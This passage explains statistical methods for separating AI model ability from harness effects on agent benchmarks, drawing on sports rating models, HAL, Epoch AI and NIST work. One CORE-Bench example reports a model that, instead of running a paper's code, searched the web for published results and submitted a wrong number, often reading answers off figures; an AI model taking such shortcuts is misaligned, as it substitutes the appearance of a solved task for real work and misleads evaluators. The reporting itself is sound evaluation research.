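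The curve is an approximation, and its top may not be at 100%. Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark can keep every model below a perfect score. If 5% of the tasks were impossible, the ceiling would be 95%, and an evaluator should count failures from 95% rather than 100%. This would raise model D's converted score only from 78% to 79%, but it would raise the converted score of a model with 92% in harness 2 from 88% to 90%.

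Scores close to the ceiling are hard to convert even when the curve is right. On a 100-task benchmark, solving one more task raises a model's log-odds by 0.04 if it starts at 50%, but by 0.70 if it starts at 98%, which is more than the harness's entire effect in the example. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so statisticians sometimes add half a success and half a failure, which gives 100 out of 100 a value of 5.3. Adding one of each instead gives 4.6, and the data provide no basis for choosing between the two.

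This matters more when the harness effect is large. If the effect is small, a near-perfect score converts to another high score, so the error in points is modest. With a large effect, a near-perfect score can't be usefully converted, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. The leading models' scores were nearly equal with the Provider Adapter but widely spread in the Standard harness, and no formula could have recovered the Standard scores from the Provider Adapter ones.

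Scores near the floor have the same problem. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes weak models whose accuracies all fell between 10% and 15%, but whose estimated abilities differed widely when the analysis accounted for which questions each had answered. Results for individual tasks can therefore make some comparisons possible when total scores don't, unless a model solves every task or none.

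### Anthropic's experiment with computing resources

The machine that runs a test can also raise or lower every model's score. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, each run in a container, an isolated environment with its own allowance of memory and processor time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, a post from February 2026, reports that the company's scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because containers crashed.

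The benchmark recommends resources for each task. Anthropic's servers guaranteed each container the recommended amount and shut it down if it used more, even for a moment. The leaderboard's servers allowed short spikes. To measure the effect of this difference, Anthropic ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement (1x) to no cap.

| Change in resources | Infrastructure failures | Change in success rate |
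| --- | --- | --- |
| From 1x to 3x | 5.8% to 2.1% | Just under 2 points, within noise |
| From 3x to uncapped | 2.1% to 0.5% | Almost 4 points |
| From 1x to uncapped | 5.8% to 0.5% | 6 points |

Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra memory mostly prevented crashes. Crashes fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate rose by less than 2 points because most of the crashed runs would have given a wrong answer anyway.

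Above 3x, success rose faster than crashes fell. Even if every prevented crash had become a success, that would explain only 1.6 of the nearly 4 points gained. The rest came from approaches that needed the memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites. For example, one task requires a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models start by installing the standard Python data-science packages, which exhausts a strict memory limit before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

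So a generous setting makes the benchmark easier, especially for a model that uses heavy tools. Anthropic repeated the experiment on other Claude models and found gains of different sizes, which it doesn't report. In its test on SWE-bench, with 227 problems and ten attempts at each, five times the memory added only 1.54 points, so an evaluator can't apply a correction from one benchmark to another.

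Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed resource allowance and a higher limit. The gap should be wide enough to prevent crashes but narrow enough that scores at the two levels stay within noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that puts the limit at about three times the allowance. Until evaluators document and match their settings, Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points. That threshold suits moderate differences in resources. But the same model's score moved by 6 points between the tightest limit and no limit, so a 5-point lead would also be doubtful if one of the models might have run without a limit.

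### Checking for a constant shift

Anchors never gain exactly the same amount, since chance alone would spread their results. The check is whether they differ by more than chance would produce. If anchor i gains dᵢ in log-odds with a standard error of sᵢ, and the average gain is d̄ (weighted toward the more precise anchors), the evaluator computes

Q = Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / sᵢ²

If the shift is the same for all k anchors, Q should be near k − 1. A much larger value means the harness helps some models more than others, which often happens.

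Three anchors on 100 tasks are a weak check of whether the shift is constant. Log-odds gains of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, each with a standard error of 0.3, give Q = 2, which is the average value a constant shift would produce. Yet correcting for a gain of 0.2 would lower model D's score from 85% to 82%, while correcting for a gain of 0.8 would lower it to 72%.

A larger set of anchors comes from Amazon. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran thirteen models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a single harness, first with the benchmark's memory and time limits and then without them. Each model attempted each of the 89 tasks five times per setting. The paper's text puts the benefit of removing the limits at 5 to 10 points, but its tables show a wider range:

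| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 79.1% | 6.5 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 | 0.56 |

On this evidence alone, an evaluator couldn't reject a constant shift of about 0.28, even though these gains look far from constant. With 445 attempts per setting, each gain has a standard error of about 0.15. Q is about 16 over all thirteen models. If the shift were constant, Q would average 12 and would be at least 16 about one time in five.

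However, the check is more lenient than it seems, because the standard errors treat all 445 attempts as independent when they are repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. A model probably solves many of those tasks every time and others never, so its total should vary less between reruns than the formula implies. Task-by-task results would allow a stricter check.

Q also doesn't account for any order in the gains, and here the weaker models tended to gain less. The four models that scored below 55% with the limits on gained 0.12 on average, and the other nine gained 0.35. The difference is 2.7 times its standard error, but this is weaker evidence because the split was chosen after looking at the data. Gupta and colleagues report that most of the improvement came from a handful of tasks that kept running out of time, and they name five. Lifting the time limit on a hard task can only help a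 model that can solve it, which may be why the weaker models gained so little.

When gains rise steadily with ability, a conversion can rescale scores as well as shift them. Burga León gives the formula for exams in *Common-Item (or Common Person) Equating with Different Test Discriminations*. Applied here, the formula uses scores in log-odds. It subtracts the anchors' average without limits from a model's score without limits, multiplies the difference by the ratio of the anchors' spread with limits to their spread without limits (0.81 for these thirteen), and adds the anchors' average with limits. A model that scored 85% without limits would convert to 78%, compared with 81% under a constant shift.

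## Separating model from harness when many combinations are missing

Converting a score from one harness to another requires anchor models that have run in both. On a public leaderboard with dozens of models and a dozen harnesses, most models have run in only one or two, and the two models a reader wants to compare may never have run in the same one. The comparison may still be possible if other models link their harnesses. Sports analysts handle the same problem with a single regression that estimates the effects of every competitor and every condition at once.

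### Adjusted plus-minus in basketball

A basketball player's plus-minus is the number of points by which his team outscored its opponents while he was on court. It is easy to count but misleading, because a weak player who shares the court with four stars will have a good one. Adjusted plus-minus corrects for the other nine players. Rosenbaum (2004), in *Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win*, gave the first detailed public account of the method. He cut two seasons of games into stretches without a substitution, more than 60,000 per season, and fitted one equation to all of them:

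margin = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

The margin is the home team's lead over that stretch, per 100 possessions. Each player has an x, which is 1 if he is on court for the home team, −1 if he is on court for the visitors and 0 if he is not playing. His b is the number of points he adds to the margin when the other nine players stay the same, and b₀ is the home advantage.

Substitutions make it possible to estimate each player's contribution separately. A line-up might outscore its opponents by 6 points per 100 possessions, then by only 2 after one player replaces another. If nobody else has changed, this is evidence that the player who left is worth 4 points more than his replacement. The regression combines thousands of these comparisons, including indirect ones between players who never met.

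Rosenbaum rated Kevin Garnett highest, at 19.3 points better than average. But six others in the top twenty had standard errors of 4.3 to 6.3 points, so their high ratings could have been mostly luck.

Sill (2010), in *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*, blamed overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of past games so closely that predictions of future games get worse. His remedy was ridge regression, which chooses the ratings w that minimise

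Σ pᵢ(tᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ Σ wⱼ²

Here pᵢ is the number of possessions in stretch i, tᵢ is the actual margin and w·xᵢ is the margin the ratings predict. The first sum measures how badly the ratings fit the games. The second sum is a penalty that grows as ratings move further from zero, so a player keeps an extreme rating only if enough data support it. This is a form of shrinkage, and λ sets its strength. With λ at zero, the method is ordinary regression.

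Sill chose λ by repeatedly fitting the ratings to most of the games and checking them on the rest. He then predicted the final margins of games from March and April 2009, which he had kept out of the fitting:

| Method | Root-mean-square error, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Predict the average home win every time | 12.58 |
| Ordinary regression, one season | 12.76 |
| Ordinary regression, three seasons | 12.01 |
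| Ridge regression, one season | 11.54 |
| Ridge regression, three seasons | 11.47 |

With one season of data, ordinary regression did worse than a model that ignored the players. Ridge regression did better with one season than ordinary regression did with three.

The penalty also changed the ranking, moving Steve Blake, a guard, from the 22nd percentile to the 73rd. Because ratings can depend so heavily on λ, Stanford University's course notes *STATS 50 Regularized Adjusted Plus Minus* tell analysts to report the value of λ with the ratings.

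Sill points out that adding the penalty is equivalent to assuming, before looking at any games, that players' ratings follow a bell curve around zero. His best λ for one season, 2,000, corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

### Driver and car in Formula One

Formula One is closer to AI evaluation, because each result comes from pairing a driver with a car. Teams generally enter two nearly identical cars, so comparing teammates shows which driver is better, while comparing a driver's results before and after a change of team shows which car is better. For example, Kimi Räikkönen's finishing positions dropped noticeably when he left Ferrari for Alfa Romeo in 2019, although he still slightly outperformed his new teammate. The Correspondent's *How to win in Formula One* reports that drivers race in seven different cars on average over a career, which gives analysts many such comparisons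 between cars.

Bell, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Formula for success*, analysed every championship season from 1950 to 2014, leaving out the Indianapolis 500. Their basic equation is

points = average + driver + team + team in that year + error

with the points transformed to fit a bell curve. The fourth term allows a team to build an unusually good car for one season. Instead of fitting each driver and team freely, Bell and colleagues assumed that the driver effects come from one bell curve and the team effects from another, and estimated the width of each curve from the results. Statisticians call these random effects. They shrink noisy estimates much as ridge regression does, but the data help to determine how strongly.

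The widths of the curves also show how much each component matters. Bell and colleagues attributed 86% of the variation to teams and 14% to drivers, using only seasons from 1979 onwards, when teams were more clearly defined.

van Kesteren and Bergkamp (2022), in *Bayesian Analysis of Formula One Race Results*, put the team's share at 88% for 2014 to 2021. They modelled the finishing order of 160 races, with 51 drivers and 19 teams, and expressed each driver's skill in log-odds. A driver rated 0.3 above an otherwise equal rival should finish ahead of him 57% of the time. They left out cars that failed to finish, so neither breakdowns nor crashes count against anyone.

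*Drivers of Success* (2026) fits a newer model to the same seasons, adding qualifying times and letting abilities change from one race to the next. It finds that drivers' abilities are generally steadier than cars', and that the car contributes more to performance than the driver in many pairings, though not all.

A share of 88% means that the cars on the grid differed much more than the drivers did, and anyone who reaches Formula One is already an excellent driver. It doesn't mean that the car did 88% of the work in any given win. If the cars were identical, the same drivers would account for nearly all the variation that isn't luck. Likewise, on a leaderboard with three similar models and ten very different harnesses, harnesses would account for most of the variation, but models would if the mix were reversed.

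van Kesteren and Bergkamp also assume that drivers' skills are unrelated to the quality of their teams. This is doubtful, since the best teams can usually hire the best drivers. If good drivers rarely leave good cars, there is little evidence about who deserves the credit, and the assumed bell curves settle much of the split. AI evaluators should expect the same difficulty if the strongest models mostly run in harnesses that their makers have carefully tuned.

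### Linking eras through overlapping careers

Competitors can be much further apart than two drivers in different teams. Ty Cobb retired from baseball in 1928 and Tony Gwynn made his debut in 1982, so no pitcher faced both. *Bridging Different Eras in Sports* (Berry, Reese and Larkey, 1999) compares players across such gaps in baseball, ice hockey and golf, using overlapping careers to link the eras. Some of Cobb's opponents played into the 1930s alongside younger players who were still active in the 1940s, and further overlaps continue the chain to Gwynn.

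Their model treats a player's record as the sum of his ability, the effect of his age and the difficulty of the season. It has to include age because a player who links two seasons is always older in the later one. If a hitter's average falls from .300 at 27 to .270 at 37, the pitching may have improved or he may have slowed down. Data from players of other ages in the same seasons help separate the two explanations.

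A model run in two harnesses can help compare them if the model stays the same between runs. A fixed set of weights doesn't change over time, but the company serving a model can change it without changing its name. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) found that some providers swapped the weights behind an unchanged address without notice. If this happened between a model's runs in two harnesses, the regression would count the change as part of the difference between the harnesses.

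### The same regression for AI models

The corresponding equation for AI evaluation is

log-odds of success = task + model + harness

Easier tasks, stronger models and more helpful harnesses have higher terms. If the three terms are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.3, they add up to log-odds of 0.4, and the model should succeed about 60% of the time. The harness term shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every model, as in the correction with anchor models. The regression makes that correction for all the harnesses at once, using every model that has run in more than one of them.

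Only differences between models, or between harnesses, are meaningful here, because adding 1 to every model's term and subtracting 1 from every harness's term leaves every prediction unchanged. Analysts therefore fix a reference point, for instance by making the harness terms average zero.

An evaluator can turn this into a ridge regression by adding one penalty on the squared model terms and another on the squared harness terms. The random-effects version assumes that each set of terms follows a bell curve and estimates each curve's width. A mixed model is an equation that combines random effects with ordinary fixed terms.

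Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend random effects for AI evaluations in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute. They mention harnesses among the conditions whose effects this method can estimate, and say it works even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation because each estimate also uses information from the others.

This borrowing depends on knowing how much harnesses typically differ. Dozens of models may be enough to estimate the spread of the model terms, but two or three harnesses provide little information about the spread of the harness terms. The results then depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumption about the harness spread.

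### Comparing two models through a third

Suppose model A has run in harnesses 1 and 2, model B in 2 and 3, and model C only in 3. Each run consists of 100 independent tasks of similar difficulty, with these made-up scores:

| Model | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Harness 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 55% | not run |
| B | not run | 45% | 58% |
| C | not run | not run | 60% |

C's 60% is higher than either of A's scores, but A and C were never tested in the same harness. They can be compared through B, which was tested with A in harness 2 and with C in harness 3. In harness 2, A is ahead of B by ln(55/45) − ln(45/55) = 0.40 in log-odds. In harness 3, B is behind C by 0.08. Combining the two differences puts A ahead of C by 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32, and the equation predicts that A would score about 67% in harness 3.

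The estimate combines four runs, and each adds sampling error. At a success rate near 50%, the log-odds from 100 tasks have a variance of 1/(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.04. Four runs give a total variance of 0.16, so the standard error is √0.16 = 0.40. A direct test of A and C in one harness would involve only two runs, with a standard error of √0.08 = 0.28. The evaluator would need 200 tasks in each run to get the same standard error through B.

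The 95% interval for A's lead is about −0.5 to 1.1, so we can't tell from these data which model is better. Longer chains give less precise estimates because each extra model between A and C adds two runs. With five models in between, the standard error would be 0.69.

A's run in harness 1 doesn't help compare A with C. No other model ran in harness 1, so we can't tell whether A's 50% there reflects the model or the harness. A leaderboard can therefore contain a lot of data that doesn't help with a particular comparison.

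The result also can't be checked, because the table has five scores and the equation has five quantities to estimate (three models and three harnesses, less one for the reference point). The equation therefore fits the scores perfectly whether or not it is true. If harness 3 suited B unusually well, the error would carry over in full to the estimate for A and C.

Running C in harness 2 as well would solve both problems. The evaluator could compare A with C directly and check whether the indirect comparison through B gives a similar result. Combining the two comparisons would lower the standard error from 0.40 to 0.26 but require 100 more tasks.

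### When the link is missing

Without B's run in harness 3, C has no connection to the other two models. Its 60% could come from a strong model in a weak harness or the reverse. Ordinary regression then has no unique solution, and some software will give an error or drop a term. A penalised regression still gives an estimate, because the penalty favours one solution over the others.

With the average fixed at 50% and a very light penalty, the lead it reports depends on how heavily the analyst penalises each set of terms:

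| Penalty | A's estimated lead over C |
| --- | --- |
| Models and harnesses equally | −0.05 |
| Models a quarter as heavily as harnesses | −0.20 |
| Harnesses a quarter as heavily as models | 0.10 |

When model and harness effects are penalized equally, the regression attributes half of C's advantage over 50% to each. Changing the penalty changes the split and, here, which model comes out ahead. With B's missing run restored, a very light penalty gives A a lead of 0.32 in all three cases. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* states that priors can produce estimates for disconnected parts of a dataset but can't supply the missing evidence.

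More tasks wouldn't help separate C's effect from that of harness 3. Even if all three models had attempted identical tasks, C's results would still measure only how well C and harness 3 work together. That is enough to compare C in harness 3 with A in harness 2.

Before fitting a regression, an evaluator can draw a dot for each model and each harness, and a line for each run that joins its model to its harness. The data are connected if every dot can be reached from every other along the lines. Otherwise, the regression can compare models only within each connected group. The drawing also shows weak points, such as a single run that is the only link between two groups.

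The ice hockey twins Henrik and Daniel Sedin usually played at the same time for the Vancouver Canucks, which made their individual contributions hard to separate. Macdonald (2010), in *A Regression-based Adjusted Plus-Minus Statistic for NHL Players*, found that Daniel spent 92% of his playing time with Henrik when the teams had equal numbers on the ice. The brothers' ratings had standard errors of about 0.33 goals per 60 minutes, the largest of any regular players. The regression also gave Henrik most of the credit for their attacking and Daniel most of the credit for their defending, which Macdonald found strange. By contrast, the ten skaters with the smallest errors had all played for at least two teams in three seasons.

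A regression penalty is valuable when a link is weak but present. On power plays, when the opposing team is a man short, the Detroit forward Pavel Datsyuk spent 90% of his time with his teammate Nicklas Lidstrom. *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression* (Macdonald, 2012) reports that ordinary regression rated Datsyuk, one of the league's best forwards, below zero and Lidstrom at an implausible 4 goals per 60 minutes. Ridge regression moved both to believable values. It could use the 10% of the time that Datsyuk spent without Lidstrom and Lidstrom's time with other players.

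If a model has run only in its maker's harness, and no other model has used that harness, there are no results for either one without the other, whereas the Sedin twins had at least some time on the ice apart. There is also no reason to expect a model and a piece of software to deserve equal credit, even if an equal split might be a fair guess for twin brothers.

Often the maker's harness has also run the company's older models. The regression can then rank these models against one another, but not against other companies' models. Running just one of them in a harness that other companies' models have used would let the regression compare all of them with those models.

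### Which combinations HAL has filled

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), led by researchers at Princeton University, is an attempt to test more combinations of models and harnesses. In HAL's terminology, the software around a model is a "scaffold", and the "harness" is the infrastructure that runs tests in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines.

For the published study, Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. They ran some models at two effort settings, for a total of twelve configurations. The study included 21,730 rollouts (single attempts at a task) and cost about $40,000. Before HAL, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same harness.

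The grid of models and benchmarks is missing only the two configurations of Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. The researchers estimated that those runs would cost about $20,000, so they tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 there instead.

The grid of models and harnesses is much sparser. The study used two harnesses each on Online Mind2Web, CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing scientific papers) and SWE-bench Verified Mini, but only one on each of the other six benchmarks. The researchers removed a second harness for the airline benchmark TAU-bench after discovering that its prompt contained examples from the test, so the leaderboard lost its comparison between harnesses on that benchmark.

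Four of the study's benchmarks, including the general-assistant test GAIA, were each run in a single harness that was used for no other benchmark. Low scores on GAIA could therefore be due to hard tasks or a poor harness, and an evaluator can't tell which from the data. The evaluator can still compare the models with one another in that harness.

The researchers compared a specialised harness with a general-purpose one they had built themselves. The specialised harness scored higher for 9 of 12 configurations on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. This is good evidence that the specialised harness tends to raise scores, though it doesn't show that the effect was the same size for every model.

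HAL has since grown. *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, which fits an extended random-effects version of the equation above to HAL's data, counts 54 models and 13 harnesses, treating each effort setting as a separate model. Its counts for each benchmark show how many combinations exist:

| Benchmark | Models | Harnesses | Combinations run | Share of possible combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
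| AssistantBench | 18 | 2 | 30 | 83% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 3 | 56 | 55% |
| GAIA | 21 | 2 | 34 | 81% |
| Online Mind2Web | 13 | 2 | 23 | 88% |
| SciCode | 17 | 3 | 37 | 73% |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 2 | 25 | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 2 | 26 | 54% |
| TAU-bench Airline | 23 | 3 | 42 | 61% |
| USACO | 13 | 2 | 14 | 54% |

About two thirds of the possible combinations exist, but the percentages are less informative than the number of models that ran in both harnesses. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, 13 models account for 14 combinations, so only one model ran in both. Any estimate of the difference between those two harnesses from USACO alone depends on that model, as the comparison of A and C depended on B. On Online Mind2Web, ten of the 13 models ran in both harnesses.

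By the same arithmetic, only two models ran in both harnesses on SWE-bench Verified Mini. This is hard to reconcile with the twelve configurations Kapoor and colleagues compared on that benchmark, so the later dataset may omit some runs or label them differently.

Taken together, the nine benchmarks are connected because one harness covers eight of them, a second harness links the ninth to AssistantBench, and nine models appear on all nine. Evaluators can use these links to estimate a harness's effect on USACO from its results elsewhere, but only if they assume that a harness helps about as much on one benchmark as on another. That assumption is strong for a general-purpose harness used on both programming contests and airline bookings.

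### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same linking principle to compare models tested on different benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index places models and benchmarks on one scale, using the S-shaped curve from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI currently fits this curve to 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models, excluding those with fewer than four benchmark scores.

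Here benchmarks take the place of harnesses, and models are the bridges. A model from 2023 may have scores on HellaSwag, an old test of common sense, but none on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A 2026 model may have the reverse. Models released in between connect the old and new models because they have scores on both old and new benchmarks. The best bridges score well away from the floor and the ceiling on both.

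Epoch AI adjusts some scores before fitting the curve. It rescales scores on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero. It also raises scores on benchmarks with known errors. For example, it found errors in 43% of the problems in an early version of FrontierMath's first three tiers, which leaves a maximum of 57%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 40/57, or about 70%.

The index has no term for the harness. When a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, such as thinking effort or API provider, Epoch AI takes the highest, because it wants to capture the upper end of what each model can do. Models that people have tested more often have therefore had more chances at a high score.

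If every model took a benchmark in the same harness, and the harness affected them all equally, its effect becomes part of the benchmark's difficulty and doesn't favour any model. Epoch AI runs 13 of the index's benchmarks itself, and these roughly fit this case, although its harness has changed over time. Another 32 come from outside leaderboards and 14 from developers' own reports, where harnesses and prompts can differ from model to model. When they do, the regression counts part of their effect on scores as a difference in capability.

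One unusual score has a limited effect on a model's overall estimate. Suppose a better harness adds 0.5 to a model's log-odds on one benchmark. If the model has ten equally weighted scores, on benchmarks with equally steep curves, its overall estimate rises by 0.05 on the same scale. With four scores, the minimum, it rises by 0.125. But averaging does not remove the bias when a developer uses a better harness for its own model on every benchmark.

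### NIST's case for mixed models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has recommended mixed models as an addition to evaluators' usual methods in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3). The report first distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all the questions that could have been in it. Uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger because it includes the chance involved in which questions were chosen for the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

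Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but often with narrower confidence intervals. The added precision comes from making more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

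A mixed model also estimates the difficulty of each question, which can expose faults in a benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

The method can also separate kinds of variation that are not visible in an average score. The models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables of penguins and one about judging formal arguments. They tended to get the same penguin questions right or wrong each time, but their answers to a given question varied more on the argument task. Repeating each question would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the argument task, while the penguin task would benefit more from new questions.

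The summary describes no comparison of harnesses, and the three benchmarks are question-and-answer tests that hardly need a harness. Generalized accuracy accounts for new questions but not new harnesses, so its confidence interval can be narrow even if the models would rank differently in another harness. An evaluator could add a harness term to the same mixed-effects model, but estimating it would require enough models run in more than one harness to link all the harnesses, which wasn't necessary for the 22-model demonstration.

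## Harnesses that help some models more than others

Rafael Nadal and Roger Federer played each other 40 times as professionals, and Nadal won 24. A single rating for each player, fitted to all 40 matches, would give Nadal a 60% chance of beating Federer on any court. But Nadal won 14 of their 16 matches on clay, while Federer won three of the four on grass. Clay slows the ball and makes it bounce high, which suited Nadal's heavy topspin, and grass keeps it low and fast. Analysts therefore often keep a separate rating for each surface. Grass ratings are noisy because players have few matches on grass each year, so analysts often blend them with the players' overall ratings.

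An effect that depends on the pairing, such as Nadal's advantage on clay, is an interaction. In AI evaluation, the interaction is the part of a harness's effect that differs from one model to another. The regression for linking models and harnesses left it out, since its harness term shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount. Including it means adding a term for each combination of model and harness:

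log-odds of success = task + model + harness + model-by-harness

If the first three terms predict log-odds of 0.2 for a model in a harness, but its actual log-odds there are 0.6, the model-by-harness term is 0.4.

### How a change of harness can reverse a ranking

When models A and B run in the same harness, the harness term cancels, and A's lead is

lead = (A's model term − B's model term) + (A's interaction − B's interaction)

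Even if model A leads model B overall, B can outscore A in some harnesses because of interactions between model and harness. This happens in any harness where B's interaction term exceeds A's by more than A's overall lead. Without interactions, A's lead would be the same in every harness.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in each of seven harnesses on 274 general tasks, such as cleaning sales data. Automated checks marked the finished files and gave partial credit. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 trailed DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 60.0 to 64.8 in Claude Code but led by 69.5 to 66.2 in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. Averaged over the two harnesses, Kimi-K3 is about 0.8 points behind, and the interaction between model and harness shifts that gap by about 4 points in either direction. Each combination ran only once, so each score has a standard error of up to 3 points.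 Searching all 45 possible pairs of models would also turn up some reversals by chance.

On CORE-Bench v1.1, the interaction is too large to be luck. This is a corrected set of 39 tasks in which a system has to reproduce a result from a scientific paper's code. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, report these scores:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Maker's own harness |
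| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |

Opus 4.6 solved 19 more tasks than GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent and one fewer in OpenCode. A one-task difference is weak evidence of which model is better in OpenCode, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the loss of a 19-task lead. Reasoning settings weren't fully matched, and GPT-5.4 had a higher effort setting in OpenCode than in CORE-Agent. The higher setting probably explains little of the change, because GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex at the same medium effort it had in CORE-Agent.

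One of the tasks shows how the same harness can hurt one model and not another. In CORE-Agent, the links to the paper's data were broken. Opus 4.6 repaired them and ran the code. GPT-5.4 instead searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex, GPT-5.4 ran the code, fixed a crash and got the right answer.

GPT-5.4 also took its answer from an image of a figure in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% in Codex. When systems read answers from figures after giving up on the original code, they were right only about half the time.

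Interaction also limits how accurately anchor models can convert a score, because a new model may gain more or less from a harness than the anchors did on average. Suppose gains vary across models with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds. Model D's converted score in the earlier example was 78%. Even if the evaluator knew the average gain exactly, the 95% range for that score would run from about 66% to 86%, and more anchors wouldn't narrow it.

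### What a leaderboard can rank reliably

Examiners have a similar problem when a pupil's essay mark depends on who marked it. They can use generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, such as pupils, questions and markers. They can then estimate how well a ranking would hold up with different questions and markers.

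*Agent Evaluation Reliability* applies the theory to HAL's results, with models in place of pupils and harnesses in place of markers. The data consist of 29,923 attempts, each recorded as a success or a failure. For each of HAL's nine benchmarks, the researchers fitted the regression above with two further interactions, one for tasks that suit particular models and one for tasks that suit particular harnesses. They treated the terms as random effects and estimated the variance of each set, which is the square of its standard deviation. The reliability of a ranking of models is then

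reliability = M / (M + T/n + I/k + E/(n × k))

n is the number of tasks and k is the number of harnesses. M, T and I are the variances of the model, task-by-model and model-by-harness terms. E is the variance from the remaining chance in each attempt, fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29, on the log-odds scale. The plain harness term doesn't appear because it can't change the order of models tested in the same harnesses.

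Reliability ranges from 0 for a worthless ranking to 1 for a perfectly reliable one. If the terms are normally distributed, as the random-effects method assumes, a ranking with a reliability of 0.5 puts two randomly chosen models in the right order 75% of the time.

When the aim is to rank systems, differences between harnesses and the interaction count as signal. Only the noise from tasks counts against the ranking, and it shrinks as n grows. The same data therefore give two very different answers:

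| Benchmark | Tasks | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
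| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems but from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. On Online Mind2Web, the web-browsing benchmark, the leaderboard would correctly order two randomly chosen systems about 95% of the time, but two randomly chosen models only about 63% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

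Extra tasks would help very little. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would add at most 0.097, on TAU-bench Airline, and only 0.005 on Online Mind2Web. More tasks shrink T/n and E/(n × k) but don't change I/k, because every new task in the same harness repeats whatever advantage that harness gives to particular models.

Suppose M is 1 and I is 0.5, close to the ratio implied by the study's pooled estimates for a typical HAL benchmark. With unlimited tasks, reliability is 1/(1 + 0.5/k), so it can't exceed 0.67 with one harness or 0.89 with four. Spreading a fixed number of attempts over more harnesses also raises reliability. If T is 1, running 100 tasks in one harness gives a reliability of 1/(1 + 0.01 + 0.5 + 0.033) = 0.65. Running 25 tasks in each of four harnesses takes the same 100 attempts per model and gives 1/(1 + 0.04 + 0.125 + 0.033) = 0.83.

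The ceilings in the table appear to be for a single harness. If so, I is about 5.5 times M on Online Mind2Web, and an evaluator would need ten harnesses to raise the ceiling from 0.153 to about 0.64.

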